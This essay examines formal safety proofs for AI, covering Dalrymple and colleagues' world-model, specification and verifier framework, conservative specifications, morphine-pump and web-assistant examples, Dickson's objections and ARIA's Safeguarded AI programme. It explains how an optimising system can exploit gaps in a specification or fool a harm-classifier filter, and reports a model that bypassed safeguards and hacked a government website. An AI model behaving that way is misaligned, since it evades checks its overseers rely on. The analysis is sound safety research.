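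In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4 was evidence that part of this worry had been too pessimistic. His claim was about specification, and he added that he was not accusing MIRI of having believed that AIs wouldn't understand human values. People had expected it to be very hard to obtain a function that they could inspect and use, and that separates good outcomes from bad ones roughly as a person would. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. If someone describes the exploding gas main and asks whether the man got what he wanted, GPT-4 will answer that he did not.

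Yudkowsky rejected this reading of his argument. He thinks it was always obvious that a sufficiently capable AI would understand what people value. In his view, the hidden complexity matters because all of it has to get into the AI's *preferences*, which is a different problem from getting the AI to predict it. Others who share his view add that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, whereas nothing similar corrects a wrong preference. Barnett accepts the difference between knowing and caring, but maintains that specifying human values was supposed to be a hard problem in its own right and has turned out to be easier than expected.

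Barnett seems right that no list of harms ever came close to what people can now get by asking a language model. This part of the dispute matters more for a safety proof, which is meant to constrain a system whatever it prefers. But his evidence comes mostly from situations that people thought to describe, while the molecular smiles example concerns situations that a machine finds by searching. Suppose a language model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. That would be an excellent record for an adviser, but a program that considers a million harmful plans would find about a hundred that pass. If one of them is the most efficient way to reach its goal, the program will choose it.

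## Must a safety proof capture the whole concept of harm?

Cyc's builders wanted a program that could answer any question an ordinary person could, so they had to give it knowledge about almost everything. A safety proof has to settle one question about one system, and it needs only a one-way guarantee, like the rule about the robot arm in its locked cage. Whoever writes the proof has to find a checkable condition, S, that no harmful action satisfies. This difference in scope is the main reply to anyone who expects a safety proof to fail because Cyc did.

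The logic of this reply is correct, but it helps in practice only if someone can find an S that excludes all harm and still lets the system do something useful.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of plans for such proofs, all with the same three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least a bound on the probability that it does.

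In the formal version, the system follows a policy π, a rule that picks the next action from everything the system has seen and done so far. The specification ψ gives each policy and world model m a number from 0 to 1, which could be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The system may run only if the verifier shows that this number is in a permitted range, for example:

```
ψ(π, m) ≥ 0.999999
```

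The specification rates a whole policy because actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. A robot that gives a patient one sleeping pill does him no harm, but giving him thirty in one night may kill him.

Where people's behaviour is unpredictable, the world model can contain a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them. For a robot arm, the model might let a visitor walk in any direction at up to two metres per second. The proof then covers a visitor who walks straight at the arm, even if the model doesn't include his reasons. The model therefore doesn't need much of the knowledge about people that Lenat's team typed in by hand.

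Dalrymple and colleagues rank eight options for the specification by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The table adds an example of each for a hospital robot.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | People judge the system by intuition | Nurses watch the robot and decide whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | "Don't hurt patients", as a language model reads it |
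| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | The arm never leaves its marked area |
| 4 | Formal rules that use neural networks for some concepts | The robot stops whenever a network detects a person in its path |
| 5 | Formal rules that an AI writes and people check part by part | Hundreds of rules on drinks, drugs and lifting, each approved by a nurse |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties | A general theory of injury |
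| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | A complete theory of what patients value |

The levels are not ranked by difficulty. Level 7 is even more ambitious than Cyc, while Mobileye's rule for following distances is at level 3. For harm in general, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition like that of Beckers and colleagues, but they call it "just a starting point" and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be challenging.

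### Forbidding too much on purpose

Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss "conservative" specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A proof that uses one has this structure:

```
1.  S(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
2.  CanDo(a) → S(a)
3.  CanDo(a) → ¬Harmful(a)
```

CanDo(a) means that the system could take action *a*. The verifier proves line 2, and line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. Line 1 is the *bridging claim*, which connects the formal condition S to harm in the ordinary sense. Since line 2 doesn't mention harm, the verifier needs no axioms about harm.

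This largely removes the problem of borderline cases, because whoever defines S can leave any doubtful action outside it without deciding whether the action is harmful. For example, people disagree about whether a missing tip harms a waiter, but the machine can be forbidden to handle tips.

A list of forbidden things is not conservative in this sense. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples of easy early targets include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine would be valuable, but the proof would not cover pathogens missing from the list. A conservative synthesiser would make only sequences that somebody had already approved, which would frustrate biologists who need new ones.

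The first drawback of a conservative S is that it makes the system less useful, because the system can't take the harmless actions that S forbids. In the extreme case, no action satisfies S and line 1 is vacuously true. If stopping is dangerous, as with the insulin pump, S has to permit at least one harmless action in every situation.

The other drawback is that line 1 remains unproved. Deriving it would require axioms about harm, which S was supposed to make unnecessary. Support for it has to come from experience and judgement, as with the default conclusion that a glass of water is harmless when nobody knows of an exception. Even if S is sharply defined, a new kind of case can make line 1 false, as egg donation did with the old axioms about mothers.

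People writing a safety proof can choose which part to leave unproved. If S is about what the machine itself does, such as how much of a drug it releases, the world model can be simple, but somebody still has to show that this amount is harmless. If S is about the outcome, such as whether the patient keeps breathing normally, it is much closer to harmlessness, but the world model must include the patient's body.

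### A pump with a dose limit

Take the morphine pump again, and suppose that the patient presses a button for each dose. Let S require that the pump never releases more than 6 milligrams in any 60 minutes, a figure chosen only for illustration. The pump records its past doses and gives a new dose d at time t only if this keeps the total within the limit:

```
Gives(d, t) → Total(t − 60, t) + d ≤ 6
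```

Between doses, the total for the past hour can only fall, as old doses drop out of the hour. The pump gives a dose only if the new total will be at most 6. So if the total starts at zero, it never exceeds 6, however often anyone presses the button. The proof requires no theory of pain, breathing or harm.

The limit makes the pump less useful for some patients. A patient who has taken opioids for years may need 10 milligrams an hour, and he will stay in pain until a doctor raises the limit.

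The bridging claim is that 6 milligrams of morphine an hour harms nobody. This is false for some patients who also take sedatives. It can also be false for patients with failing kidneys, because breakdown products of morphine build up in the body. Such a patient may slowly get worse even though every hourly dose is within the limit. The world model can also be wrong. This kind of pump measures volume, so if a nurse loads a solution five times as strong as the pump is set for, it delivers 30 milligrams an hour instead of 6.

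A hospital can investigate all this with ordinary medical evidence, such as patient records. If 3,000 patients have used the pump at this limit and none has had a serious breathing problem, the true rate among similar patients is probably below one in 1,000. The proof makes this evidence more useful because it guarantees that a pump with new software will stay within the range of doses those patients received.

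### An assistant with internet access

Suppose a company wants the same kind of guarantee for an assistant that can use the internet. It might begin with an S that lets the assistant only read web pages. The assistant could look up a train but not book a ticket, so it would already be much less useful.

Reading a web page can also cause harm. To read a page, a program sends a request to the site, and the address in the request can carry a user's private data or a command that exploits a flaw in the site. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics.

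The company could restrict the assistant to fixed addresses on a list of approved sites. That would close most of these routes, but the assistant would still talk to its user, and bad advice about chest pain can kill. If S also limited the answers to train times copied from the official timetable, the bridging claim would be quite believable, but the assistant would only do what the railway's own website already does.

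An S about outcomes would leave the assistant more useful. But Dalrymple and colleagues, who discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, point out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many different facts about the world. The specification would therefore need a very detailed world model. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This would need a reliable way to read a system's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models, and a chatbot with false beliefs could still do harm.

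Allowing for every possible human behaviour works less well for answers than for the robot arm. A visitor can approach the arm in a limited number of ways, and the arm can stop for all of them. But if the world model lets users do anything at all with an answer, hardly any answer passes, because somebody could use even a recipe to poison a guest. To allow recipes, whoever writes the world model must exclude some behaviour as too unlikely or as the user's own responsibility. Deciding what to exclude takes the same common sense that the method was meant to avoid.

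### What search does to a small error

A gap in S matters more when a program searches through many plans, as with the language model that wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. Take the same rate for candidate actions that are harmful but satisfy S, and assume that these errors are independent of one another. The probability that a search over 10,000 candidates meets at least one of them is

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63
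```

or about 63 per cent. It rises quickly with the size of the search:

| Candidates considered | Chance of meeting at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

A program can come across such a candidate without choosing it. If it picks at random among the candidates that pass, it will choose a harmful one only about once in 10,000 times. But a program that picks the most effective plan may do so far more often, because breaking an unwritten rule can be an advantage. For example, stealing a part is cheaper than buying one, so if S fails to exclude some kind of theft, a program that minimises cost will tend to choose a plan that involves it.

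Errors are usually not independent but come in groups, because one gap in S lets through every plan that uses it. If nobody thought of carbon monoxide, all plans that run a generator indoors will pass, whatever they use the power for. With an average of one error in 10,000 candidates, the chance that a search meets an error can range from 0.01 per cent, if either every candidate in a search is an error or none is, to 100 per cent, if every search contains exactly one. A hospital can therefore learn very little about its risk from the average alone.

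Assuming independence also means assuming the candidates are a random sample. But a search program that finds a promising plan then examines variations of it. If the plan is promising because it exploits a gap, most variations will too. An error rate measured on ordinary plans doesn't apply to these, and the true rate among them could be close to one.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, so a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system plans well. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. The system then has no reason to keep seeking a higher safety score, but pursuing its main goal can still lead it to exploit any gap in the specification.

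If a bridging claim is true, a program will find no harmful plan that satisfies S, however many it examines. The claim for the pump comes fairly close to being true, because the pump can vary only the time and size of each dose, and doctors have studied both. But an assistant can vary its actions in countless ways that S doesn't mention, and a good search program will try many of them.

### When a neural network decides what counts as harm

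Level 4 offers a way to avoid writing down the difficult concepts. Engineers train a neural network on examples of harmful and harmless actions, then use its output in the specification. If N(a) is the network's estimate of the probability that *a* is harmful, S could be:

```
S(a) ↔ N(a) < 0.01
```

Proving that a system satisfies this can be trivial. Engineers can put a filter in front of the system that calculates N(a) and blocks any action that scores 0.01 or more. A short proof about the filter's code then covers every action, including ones nobody has imagined, and holds even if the system searches for harmful actions that the filter will let through.

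But the proof shows only that the network rates every permitted action below 0.01. The bridging claim, that actions rated this low are harmless, now depends on the network's accuracy, and the evidence for that accuracy comes from tests on examples. A system that searches for effective plans is also, in effect, searching for plans that the network misjudges.

A more demanding proof can show that the network's output is stable. For an image classifier, a verifier can sometimes prove that changing any of a picture's pixels by less than a certain amount will not alter the answer. This rules out attacks that fool the network with invisible changes to the picture. But if the network misclassified the original picture, the proof guarantees that it also misclassifies every picture within that range.

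More training data may not solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues report that when programs learn people's preferences as a numerical function, most sources of data can't identify the right function, even in unlimited quantities. Two learned classifiers could agree on every example collected so far but disagree about a new plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. People could then judge those cases, though this can't expose an error that both candidates share.

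A proof can sometimes avoid defining the learned concept. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can state that a car must not hit one and prove this for the whole car, assuming its sensors rarely miss anybody. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But fog may cause both to miss someone at once, so here too the result depends on independence.

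The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a different approach, which replaces the network with readable code. In a toy example, the speaker's team used software to turn a network that had learned to add into Python code that did the same thing. They then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. This is impressive, but it worked because everyone agrees on what addition is. If the software extracted a readable program for detecting harm, people could look for mistakes in it, which would be a real improvement. But they would have no agreed definition of harm to use in proving the program correct.

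### Dickson's objection and the replies

Critics mostly attack the world model. A proof is about symbols with fixed rules, and Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Dickson argues that even with complete rules, it would be very hard to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. For the morphine pump, that data would have to cover the state of the patient's liver, kidneys and brain.

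The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk, makes a similar point about proposals that depend on modelling human biology. He says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental as well as practical limits. He reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This obstacle is weaker than it sounds, because programs solve many large instances of NP-complete problems in practice, and engineers can often choose a design that is easy to check.

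Supporters of verification rely on that freedom. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of them accepts that nobody can verify software in general but replies that "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". This answer works well for the pump and the caged robot arm, but less well for the assistant, because its designers cannot redesign its users or the internet. Another commenter, a self-described great proponent of code that carries its own proof, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic".

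Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that it can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, then it should do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in 1,000. However, ε has to be estimated from experience, which is scarce in new situations.

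They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and regulators would benefit from being able to read and challenge those assumptions. But a company that has only tested its system usually promises less than one that claims to have proved it safe, and Dickson's objection is strongest against the claim of proof.

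Another of their replies is that an AI system powerful enough to be a serious danger must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the system might need an accurate model of only one harmful plan, while a proof of safety needs a model that covers every harmful plan open to the system. A system can also do harm by accident, without an accurate model of anything.

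The critics and supporters agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that even with a perfect model of physics, one couldn't determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he denies that this can replace other work on AI safety, and he thinks building verified tools *instead of* generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

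### What became of Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, backed this agenda with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

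In April 2025 nine teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, ARIA cancelled a separate strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

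Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority, but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that it has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work on containing AI agents and on code in millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

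ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress, the growing threat of AI-assisted hacking and, in Ammann's account, the fading prospect of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. These reasons don't imply that the teams tried to specify harm and failed, though critics could see the change as a retreat from the hard cases. It does mean that fewer projects will test whether anyone can write an adequate world model and specification for systems that could physically injure people.

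Cybersecurity suits a conservative S unusually well. For a firewall, S can be a list of permitted connections, with everything else blocked. Many network engineers already work this way, so they would lose little by adopting such an S. There is also a precedent. In an American military research programme, verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood long attacks by hired testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

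As AI systems take over the search for proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so part of the programme aims to help people check these. They need checking even in cybersecurity. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.
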